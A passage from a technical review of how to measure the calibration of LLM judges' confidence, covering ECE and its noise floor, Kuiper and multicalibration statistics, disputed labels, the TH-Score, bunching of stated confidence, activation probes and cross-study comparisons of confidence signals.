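When confidence comes from repeated sampling, chance also affects it, to a degree that depends on the number of votes on each item. Suppose a judge is equally likely to answer "A" or "B" on some pair. With five votes, one answer must get at least three, and the majority share averages 0.69 even though the judge's true rate for each answer is 0.5. With ten votes, the average is 0.62. The majority share overstates the support for the winner because the same votes are used to pick the winner and to measure its support.

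Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this a winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* and offer a remedy in their method, Sem-ECE. The method samples many free-form answers to a question, uses an LLM judge to group those with the same meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence. The held-out version uses half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share. A judge that returns only "A" or "B" can use the same split without the grouping step.

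In tests of five commercial models on three sets of factual and expert questions, with 50 samples per question, the held-out version had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations, by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. A paired bootstrap confirmed the difference in 11 of them. But the models were overconfident, so any method that lowers confidence would tend to lower ECE. In the paper's own analysis, the held-out ECE on moderately close questions is lower but further from the value that unlimited sampling would give. Splitting the samples also leaves fewer votes for choosing the answer, or requires twice as many calls.

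### Statistics without bins

Cumulative statistics avoid the choice of bins. The researcher sorts the verdicts by confidence, subtracts each verdict's confidence from its outcome (1 or 0), and keeps a running total of the differences, divided by the number of verdicts. This total stays near zero if the judge is calibrated. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of the running total minus its lowest, including the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total miscalibration over any unbroken stretch of the confidence scale.

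Judge 1's running total is −0.005 after the verdicts at 0.65, −0.035 after those at 0.85 and −0.125 at the end. Its Kuiper statistic is 0.125, the same as its ECE, because its calibration errors all have the same sign. When a judge is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, its Kuiper statistic is smaller than an ECE that gives each level its own bin.

The Kuiper statistic has a noise floor too. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that for a calibrated model with many predictions, the statistic averages about 1.60 × √(Σ c(1 − c))/N, where c is the confidence in each prediction and N is the number of predictions. For 350 verdicts at 80% confidence, that is 0.034, which is slightly above the floor of a three-bin ECE and well below that of a ten-bin ECE. Unlike ECE, the Kuiper statistic does not depend on a choice of bins.

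Their theory also assumes that all confidence values are distinct, and they put ties in random order. When a judge uses only three confidence values, almost all its verdicts are tied, so the statistic can change slightly from one shuffle to the next. Reading the running total only after the last verdict at each value removes that problem. Cumulative statistics are also harder to interpret. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) finds that they separate calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers as the sample grows, but that their raw values are small.

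For judges, the choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. Radharapu and colleagues report both ECE and a version of the Kuiper statistic that multiplies each difference by the confidence, so that errors at high confidence count more. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, ECE was nearly the same for stated confidence (0.188) and for agreement among repeated samples (0.193), but the Kuiper statistic was much lower, and so better, for agreement (0.077) than for stated confidence (0.205). Either the weighting or the cancellation of errors in opposite directions can produce such a difference, and the two statistics alone are not enough to tell which one did.

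### Easy and hard test sets

ECE also depends on how hard the test set is. A judge that always states 0.95 has an ECE of 0.01 on a set where it is right 94% of the time and 0.30 on a set where it is right 65% of the time. A second judge that returns the same verdicts but always states 0.80 looks quite different:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, always 0.95 | ECE, always 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
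| Hard | 65% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Half easy, half hard | 79.5% | 0.155 | 0.005 |

The first judge appears excellent on the easy set and the second on the mixture, although neither judge's confidence responds to item difficulty. The fine-tuned Llama judge described earlier shows this base-rate effect, with a far lower ECE on RewardBench than on JudgeBench.

No adjustment to the formula solves this problem, because ECE correctly measures the gap on whichever items the researcher chose. Reporting accuracy and average confidence for each test set at least makes the effect visible. If accuracy falls by 29 points between two sets and average confidence does not change, a low ECE on the easier set is mostly luck. A developer who wants to know a judge's ECE in use has to label a sample of the items it will grade.

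### Errors that cancel between groups

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a single test set, as they did earlier for "yes" and "no" verdicts that shared a bin. Suppose a judge states 80% confidence for 2,000 comparisons. It chooses the longer answer in half of them and is right 70% of the time, and it is right 90% of the time in the other half. ECE is zero, but verdicts for the longer answer are wrong three times as often as the rest. Narrower bins or a larger sample wouldn't reveal this, because every verdict has the same confidence.

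Calibration within each of many groups is called multicalibration, and *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. The paper groups pairs by the order of the answers, by which one is longer, and by whether either comes from the judge's own model family. It then measures the multicalibration error:

MCE = the largest value, over all groups g, of Kuiper_g / τ_g, where τ_g = √(Σ c(1 − c)) / n_g

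Kuiper_g is the Kuiper statistic for the n_g items in the group, and τ_g is the scale of the variation expected by chance. The measure comes from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Kuiper statistic instead of ECE because the Kuiper statistic needs no bins and far fewer observations.

In the example, each group has a gap of 0.10 and a τ of 0.4/√1,000, or 0.013, so the error is about 7.9. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* treats an error of 4.71 as strong evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated judge would exceed it in a given group less than once in 100,000 tests. When the paper tested one 30-billion-parameter judge, the error for its stated confidence was below 4.71 in only about a third of 14 combinations of benchmark and bias.

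With 100 verdicts in each group instead of 1,000, the same gap would give an error of about 2.5, while chance alone produces about 1.6 on average. Serious errors can therefore be missed in small groups, and trivial ones can exceed the threshold in very large groups. Taking the largest value over many groups also makes a high result more likely by chance. The researcher has to define the groups first, which requires either suspecting the bias already or searching for it.

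### Disputed labels

All of these calculations take the reference label as given. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority label is unsound on questions where people inherently disagree.

Suppose that, for every pair in a set, 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A judge that picks A with 60% confidence matches human opinion exactly. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the judge is right 60% of the time and its ECE is zero. If three people label each pair and the majority decides, A wins 65% of the time and the judge's ECE is 0.05. With hundreds of labellers per pair, A wins almost always and the ECE approaches 0.40. Adding labellers therefore measures the majority view more accurately but raises this judge's ECE, while lowering the ECE of a judge that picks A with 100% confidence.

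Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers on each item, including how often people chose each answer, how the answers rank and how divided people were. In this example, the judge's 60% matches the 60% of people who chose that answer, so the error is zero. This method needs many annotators per item, but most preference data sets have only one or two.

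Labeling mistakes also affect ECE, even on questions with an objective answer. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a judge that is right 95% of the time will match only 90.5% of the labels. A calibrated confidence of 0.95 then looks overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

### The TH-Score and its threshold

Tian and colleagues object to ECE on more practical grounds. A developer who accepts only high-confidence verdicts cares about how many there are and how accurate they are, but ECE averages over the whole scale. Their alternative, the TH-Score, uses only verdicts with a confidence above 100 − ε or below ε percent:

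TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Accuracy is the fraction of these verdicts that are right, and percentage is their share of all verdicts. The score is zero when they are no better than a coin flip, and it rises with both accuracy and coverage. The threshold ε is normally 10 percentage points, which Tian and colleagues chose because most models then had many verdicts in range and still differed clearly. The choice can decide which judge wins. For GPT-4.1 and the open model R1-Distill-Llama, the formula gives these scores from the accuracies and shares in the paper:

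| ε | GPT-4.1: accuracy | Share | Score | R1-Distill-Llama: accuracy | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 86% | 24.9% | 10.8 |
| 10 points | 83% | 38.0% | 15.1 | 71% | 59.4% | 13.9 |
| 15 points | 69% | 74.3% | 15.8 | 65% | 81.4% | 13.3 |

The scores printed in the paper are about half as large, but their order is the same. GPT-4.1 gave only four of its 350 verdicts a confidence above 95%, so it scores badly at the strictest threshold even though all four were right. The TH-Score also does not measure calibration in the usual sense, because a judge that states 91% and one that states 99% get the same score if their accuracy and coverage are equal. A developer who already knows the acceptance threshold can report accuracy and coverage directly, which is easier to understand than a formula that combines them.

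### What a calibration report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the result and tell whether it would apply to other data. That requires:

- the source of the confidence (stated, token probability or votes), the number of votes if any, and whether it refers to the verdict or to the claim
- who or what produced the reference labels, and how often the labellers agreed
- the number of items, the accuracy and the average confidence for each test set
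- the number of verdicts and the accuracy at each confidence value, or in each bin along with the rule for edge values
- ECE with an interval and its noise floor, next to AUROC and the Brier score, and the Brier score of a constant forecast
- results for the groups where a bias is likely, such as answer order, length and model family, with the size of each group

Even if Judge 1 were perfectly calibrated at the confidence it stated, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.03. Its actual ECE is 0.125, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.18, so it is overconfident beyond reasonable doubt. Its AUROC is 0.57, with an interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.66. That interval includes 0.5, the value for uninformative confidence, so 200 verdicts are too few to establish that its confidence carries any information.

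## How a model comes to state a confidence, and why the numbers bunch near the top

Judge 1 used only three confidence values for its 200 verdicts. Real judges can be even more repetitive, partly because a model generates the number as text, just as it does the verdict. Suppose a judge has written "Answer: False" and then "Confidence:", and its probabilities for the next token are 0.55 for "95", 0.30 for "90" and 0.15 for "70". If the developer has set the model to always pick the most likely token, it writes 95.

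On a harder item, the probabilities might be 0.45 for "95", 0.15 for "90" and 0.40 for "70". The model again writes 95, though 70 was almost as likely. The probability-weighted average is 90 for the easier item and 84 for the harder one, but the developer sees 95 both times.

In the example, 0.55 is the probability that the model writes "95", while 95 is supposed to be the probability, in percent, that the verdict is right. Generating the number as text does not by itself make it accurate. Training may teach a model to write higher numbers when it is more often right, but checking whether it has requires labelled examples.

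### Choices in the prompt

The developer chooses the scale. Hsiao's runs from 0 to 100, and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used 1 to 10. In *LiteSearch-VL*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) gave a GPT-5 judge only three values: 2 for an obvious judgment, 1 for one that required some interpretation, and 0 for an ambiguous case. Confidence can also be stated in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had models choose a confidence class and converted each class to the midpoint of its numerical range. As with the 1-to-10 ratings, the choice of values affects ECE but not AUROC, provided their order stays the same.

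A model can base each token only on the text before it, so a judge's stated confidence can reflect its verdict and any written reasoning only if they come first. Confidence stated before the verdict is a forecast about a verdict the judge has not yet written. The GPT-5 judge gave its confidence after the verdict but before a one-sentence rationale, so the rationale could not affect the number.

Reasoning before stating a confidence could help, because the judge may find a weak step and lower the number. It could also hurt, because the number then follows an argument for the verdict. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, did not ask models to explain their confidence, since the effect of an explanation might depend on the scale. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked for a solution and a confidence together, with the confidence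 first. Neither study shows whether a judge should reason before it states a number.

Many developers also require structured output, such as a JSON object with named fields, so that software can extract the number. In a pilot by Dai and Wang, about 8% of responses gave a range such as "85–90" or another non-integer when the prompt did not require an integer. A fixed format prevents this, but it does not ensure that the stated confidence is accurate.

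### Findings from 2022 to 2024

Kumaran and colleagues cite an early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

Training on human feedback adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, which can distort its token probabilities. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the numbers such models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, Cacioli notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) that the stated numbers are still overconfident when the prompt simply asks for them.

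Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a range of prompting methods in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They found that the models were persistently overconfident and that their stated confidence values were mostly round numbers near the top of the scale.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because one compares stated confidence with token probabilities and the other with accuracy. All three papers studied models that answered questions, so they did not test whether a judge's confidence is lower when its verdict on someone else's answer is wrong.

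### Saturation in recent systems

Confidences from newer models still bunch near the top. The most extreme case comes from Khaki and colleagues, who trained small agents to answer questions about images by searching the web. GPT-5 compared each answer with a reference answer and rated its own confidence. It chose 2, the top value, for all 12,400 judgments in the main evaluation and for another 2,000 in a follow-up experiment. Because the confidence never varied, its AUROC is 0.5.

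This does not show that the judge was overconfident. By the judge's count, the agents gave no answer in 6,786 of the 12,400 cases, and a missing answer is easy to mark wrong. Most of the other cases only required matching a name, date or number. Khaki and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts, so the judge's accuracy is unknown. But GPT-5 also gave a confidence of 2 for all 762 answers it labelled partly right, some of which must have required interpretation, and for two judgments whose fields contradicted each other. Khaki and colleagues concluded that the confidence field showed only that their software was working.

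Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, found similar bunching on harder material. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose Wi-Fi failures from recorded network traffic. The model wrote diagnoses instead of grading them, so it was not strictly a judge, but it also stated its confidence in each conclusion. That confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of 104 cases.

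The AUROC was 0.57, and Henry and colleagues call the stated confidence uninformative. But only 17 of the 104 cases were errors, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.42 to 0.72, and the confidence may be uninformative or moderately informative.

More varied numbers are not necessarily more informative. Henry and colleagues also calculated a reliability score from the validity of the cited evidence, agreement between repeated runs, and agreement between two models. The score ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, but its AUROC was only 0.55 for diagnoses chosen by majority vote. It was 0.41 for the full system's final output, although that output contained only four errors.

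### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang tested whether the scale contributes to the bunching. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models about general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. When the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, Gemini 100 and the Llama models 90.

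When Dai and Wang raised the lowest allowed confidence to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the stated numbers were multiples of five. These results suggest that models choose numbers partly because they are common in their training text.

The most practical finding concerns a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang measured discrimination with a statistic from psychology called meta-d′. In their version, it compares the share of right answers above a confidence threshold with the share of wrong answers above it, after converting both shares to positions on a normal curve:

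meta-d′ = z(share of right answers above the threshold) − z(share of wrong answers above the threshold)

If 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have confidence above the threshold, meta-d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. If the two shares are equal, it is zero. All six models, and a seventh added for this test, scored higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.84 to 1.92 and Gemini from 1.42 to 1.52.

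It is unclear why this happens. Each step on a 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points, so its 21 levels match the multiples of five that the models already preferred. The improvement in calibration also depends on the binning method. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-mass bins.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. Gemini stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. Even if its other values separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They also report that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the grade-school mathematics problems, which is surprisingly low for that model. If their scoring rejected some right answers, the models would look more overconfident than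 they are. Other studies support the finding that the numbers bunch, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication, preferably with judges, and a developer with labelled verdicts can test it easily.

### What happens inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether a model forms its confidence only when prompted for a number, or evaluates its answer automatically and retrieves the result later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated parts of the study on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and then a request for its confidence.

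At each token, a model computes a set of internal numbers called activations. Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break could not depend on the request for confidence, which came later in the prompt. This suggests that the model had already evaluated its answer.

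A second experiment blocked the flow of information inside Gemma. Blocking the path from the line break to the position that produces the confidence changed the stated number in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the direct path from the question and answer to that position changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model mostly retrieves a stored evaluation, though they allow that other mechanisms contribute.

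Gemma's stated confidence is more than a summary of its token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. However, stated confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

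Miao and Ungar studied smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, before any instruction training, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

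The weights of the two probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The model therefore seems to represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result shows a lack of alignment but not opposition. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each signal, which were about as far apart as random groups.

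Miao and Ungar report a stronger effect when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. The similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy, measured in a different way, went from as high as +0.26 to as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, their prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written either. The result therefore concerns a model prompted to do both tasks, and it does not show that completed reasoning makes stated confidence worse.

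Miao and Ungar then adjusted the activations on each question to make the stated number match the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11. The improvement comes from the probe, so a developer who can read a model's activations could use the probe's estimate directly, but customers of most commercial models cannot read the activations. The method also averages 50 stated numbers per question, which takes far more computation than a single pass.

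Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as failing to express information the model already has. Both can be right, because a number can come from an internal evaluation and still leave out other information about likely errors. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines "faithful calibration" as a match between expressed confidence and the model's internal confidence, whether or not expressed confidence matches accuracy.

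For example, a judge that is internally certain of a wrong verdict and states 99% is reporting its confidence faithfully, even though the verdict is wrong. Another judge's activations might differ between right and wrong verdicts while it states 95% for all of them. Better prompts or training could help the second judge reflect that difference in its stated confidence, but the first would need to get better at recognising its mistakes before its stated confidence could improve. None of these experiments tested models as judges, so they do not show which problem is more common in grading.

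### Training Gemma 3 4B to state low confidence

Cacioli measured this gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer reached 0.701, and a linear probe of its activations reached 0.805. The model therefore contained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence showed.

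Cacioli then tried to train the model to state that information. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

Training on all 2,000 questions instead raised AUROC to 0.774 in a single pass, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Cacioli added this version after seeing the first one fail and presents it as exploratory. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%, so its ECE was still about 0.18. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

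The method's training targets and the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for ten samples were both based on counts of right answers, so both required an answer key. Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency, but that term usually refers to agreement among repeated answers. Agreement can be measured without an answer key, but it can be 100% for a wrong answer.

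## Experiments comparing stated confidence with other signals

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared judges' stated confidence with at least one other signal from the same models. Their results differ on which signal is best.

| Study | Judges | Items | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 14 commercial and open models | 350 response pairs from JudgeBench | stated, ten votes, token probability |
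| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | 7 open models, 4 to 120 billion parameters | students' answers in chemistry, science and electronics | stated, five votes, token probability |
| Radharapu and colleagues | 8 open models, some fine-tuned as judges | response pairs, including JudgeBench and RewardBench | stated, ten votes, linear probe |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and three Qwen3.5 models | generated text checked against a source | stated, token probability, score from the written reasoning |

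### Ten votes against one stated number

Tian and colleagues asked each judge for its choice, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. They then dropped the request for a number, called the judge ten times on each pair and used the majority's vote share. For eight judges they also read the token probability of the verdict. Seven judges show the range of results, with ECE in percentage points:

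| Judge | Accuracy, one call | ECE, stated | Accuracy, ten votes | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 85.4% | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 78.9% | 13.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 64.3% | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 63.1% | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 49.7% | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 52.6% | 14.4 | – |
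| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 19.4% | 68.9 | 64.6 |

Excluding two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stated confidence had a lower ECE than ten votes for 9 of 12 judges. It had a lower ECE than token probability for 6 of 8 judges.

Claude Sonnet 4 was less well calibrated when its confidence was measured by vote shares over ten calls than when it stated a number. Its accuracy was 64.3% with either method. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 82% for Claude's stated numbers and 99% for its vote shares. Claude chose the same answer in nearly every call, even on the pairs it got wrong.

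DeepSeek-R1's average confidence also rose, from about 89% to 93% by the same calculation. Its ECE nevertheless fell from 12.1 to 7.2 points, because the majority verdict was right 8.6 points more often than a single verdict.

The Brier scores also suggest that R1's votes were no better than its stated confidence at showing which verdicts to doubt. With ten votes, its Brier score was 0.108, while a constant forecast equal to its accuracy would have scored 0.124. Its stated confidence scored about 0.13, against 0.178 for a constant forecast. Stated confidence therefore improved on the constant forecast by about 0.05, while the votes improved on it by less than 0.02, although the ten calls did make R1's verdicts more accurate.

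R1 and Qwen3-235B were the only two of the 12 judges whose stated confidence had a better Brier score than a constant forecast. The others were so poorly calibrated that they did no better than the constant forecast, even when their confidence helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In the TH-Score comparison, 83% of GPT-4.1's verdicts above 90% confidence were right, compared with 51% of the rest, by subtraction. For GPT-4o, the two figures are 71% and 44%. Both judges have a very high ECE, yet a developer could use their stated confidence to choose which verdicts to review. Mistral-Nemo's stated confidence would not help, because its verdicts above 90% were right 20% of the time and the others 26%.

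The paper's TH-Scores are less reliable than its ECEs. One table gives 17.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.6 for Qwen3-235B, but another implies the reverse, so one table probably has the two models swapped. Their ECEs for stated confidence differ by only 0.3 points, so a similar swap there would not affect anything above.

### Accuracies near 20% on a two-way choice

Guessing between two answers should give an accuracy of 50%. If a judge were really right on only 20% of pairs, reversing its verdicts would give an accuracy of 80%.

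JudgeBench's scoring rule probably explains these figures. *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and marks the judge wrong if it picks different answers or declares a tie both times. A judge that guesses at random would therefore score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score 0%, so 20% is an ordinary score for a weak judge. Outputs that the software could not read may also have counted as errors.

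The results of Radharapu and colleagues fit this explanation. Their eight judges' accuracy on JudgeBench pairs ranged from 55% to 80%, and their standard 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 64%. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 42% in the tests by Tian and colleagues. The two studies may also differ in model version and choice of pairs.

If the strict rule applied, it also raised the ECEs, because a judge's confidence refers to one verdict but the rule requires two correct verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of single verdicts, always states 80%, and makes its errors independently in the two orders. It satisfies the rule on 64% of pairs, so its ECE is 16 points even though its confidence in each verdict is perfectly calibrated. Mistral-Nemo's ECE of 74 points may therefore overstate its overconfidence in single verdicts.

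The comparison between signals is more reliable because the rule lowers accuracy for both. When a judge is overconfident throughout and its accuracy is the same with both methods, as Claude's was, the rule does not change the difference between the two ECEs.

### Five votes on students' answers

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues gave judges a question, a student's response and one rubric item, and asked whether the response satisfied the item. The three sets contain 8,392, 10,804 and 3,559 responses, so chance affects the results much less than it does with 350 pairs. Averaged over the seven judges and three sets, ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for five votes and 0.235 for token probability. When the methods were compared on the same responses for each judge separately, stated confidence did better for at least six of the seven judges in every comparison.

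The poor result for votes follows from simple arithmetic. All five votes agreed on 89.5% of the responses, four agreed on 6.1%, and three on 4.5%. The average vote share was therefore:

0.895 × 1.0 + 0.061 × 0.8 + 0.045 × 0.6 ≈ 0.97

The majority grade was right about 74% of the time. The 0.23 gap between 0.97 and 0.74 accounts for almost all of the ECE.

Other judges are similarly consistent across repeated runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two commercial judges ten times on comparisons for 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in every run on 92.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82% with the answers in one order and 76% in the other. Vote shares therefore indicate uncertainty on only a minority of these comparisons.

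Unanimity also limits how well votes can rank the grades. About 26% of the majority grades were wrong, but only 10.5% had a split vote. Even if every split vote had belonged to a wrong grade, 60% of the errors would have tied with the right grades at 1.0, and AUROC could not have exceeded 0.70. The actual averages were lower still:

| Signal | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models |
|---|---|---|
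| Stated confidence | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Five votes | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

Each range covers the three sets of answers. None of these signals is strong. A signal with an AUROC of 0.64 still ranks a wrong grade above a right one in about a third of comparisons, counting ties as half.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also calculated how many grades a school could accept automatically if it wanted at most 10% of them to be wrong. On the science questions in SciEntsBank, the school could accept an average of 31% of the larger models' grades using stated confidence, 20% using token probability and 0.4% using votes. Votes did so badly because nearly all grades were unanimous and too many of those were wrong. Unanimous grades all have a vote share of 1.0, so the school can't use votes to choose among them. On the chemistry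 answers, it could accept only 4% of grades using stated confidence and none using the other two signals.

Token probability had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence on SciEntsBank, but the school could automate fewer grades with it. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the number of grades a school can safely accept depends on how many of the highest-ranked grades are wrong.

The choice of grader mattered about as much as the choice of signal. With stated confidence, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668, while the other three large models averaged 0.157 and 0.615. On the chemistry answers, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance.

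### A linear probe and its 4,000 labels

Radharapu and colleagues added a signal from inside the judge, a linear probe that reads the activations in one of the model's layers at the last token. The layer depends on the judge; in the 8-billion-parameter Llama it is the 16th. They fitted the probe's weights on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half on correctness questions and half on human preferences. The fitting minimises the Brier score, which rewards calibration as well as discrimination. They set outputs below 0 to 0 and outputs above 1 to 1.

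The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a single pass, while the votes took ten. Neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench was part of the training data. Four of the judges show what happened, with ECE in each signal's column:

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | Stated | Votes | Probe | RewardBench accuracy | Stated | Votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
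| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 67% | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 94% | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 55% | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 | 84% | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe had the lowest ECE for seven of the eight judges on JudgeBench, but on the easier RewardBench it had the highest ECE for all four judges in the table.

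Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to cautious probes as well as the base-rate effect described earlier, and they consider caution desirable where a confident error would do serious harm. But the results suggest a less favorable explanation for at least one probe, that its average confidence hardly changed with the judge's accuracy. If the probe for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge was underconfident throughout RewardBench, its average confidence there was about 65%. Its average on JudgeBench was at most 68%, although the judge's accuracy differed by 29 points between the two sets. The probe's average stayed fairly close to the judge's accuracy on the collections that supplied the training examples, which was about 60%.

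So this probe has the same weakness as the stated confidence it was meant to replace, though its usual confidence is lower. The probe for the standard 70-billion-parameter Llama seems to have responded more to difficulty. Its average confidence was at most 72% on JudgeBench and, if it was underconfident throughout, about 82% on RewardBench.

On JudgeBench, the probe also had the higher AUROC averaged over seven judges, 0.62 against 0.60 for stated confidence. The probe's largest gain was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 0.47 to 0.52, both close to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.64 against 0.62. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, too few to draw firm conclusions from differences this small.

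The probe's much lower ECE therefore comes mostly from matching its average confidence to how often each judge is right. The probe was trained on 4,000 labels that contain this information, while the stated confidence and votes were not adjusted using any labels. A fairer test would recalibrate stated confidence on the same 4,000 labels before comparing it with the probe. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from the activations and how much from the labels.

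Besides needing access to the activations, the developer may have to fit the probe again whenever the judge changes.

### Confidence from the judge's written reasoning

Developers who cannot see inside a judge can still read what it writes. VERDI, the method of Qi and colleagues, applies to judges that check generated text against a source. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims in the text, check each one and then give a verdict, all in one call. Ordinary software then calculates three quantities from the result:

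- step-verdict alignment, the fraction of intermediate conclusions that support the final verdict
- claim-level margin, the fraction of claims on the majority side
- evidence grounding, the fraction of the judge's quotations that really occur in the source, with longer quotations counting more

The software also counts words, hedges such as "however", negations and quotations. A logistic regression learns from labelled verdicts how much weight to give each of these seven features, then turns their weighted sum into a probability.

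The idea is that a judge's reasoning often conflicts with its verdict when the verdict is wrong. On one rubric about the accuracy of claims about job seekers, the alignment between reasoning and verdict averaged 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones.

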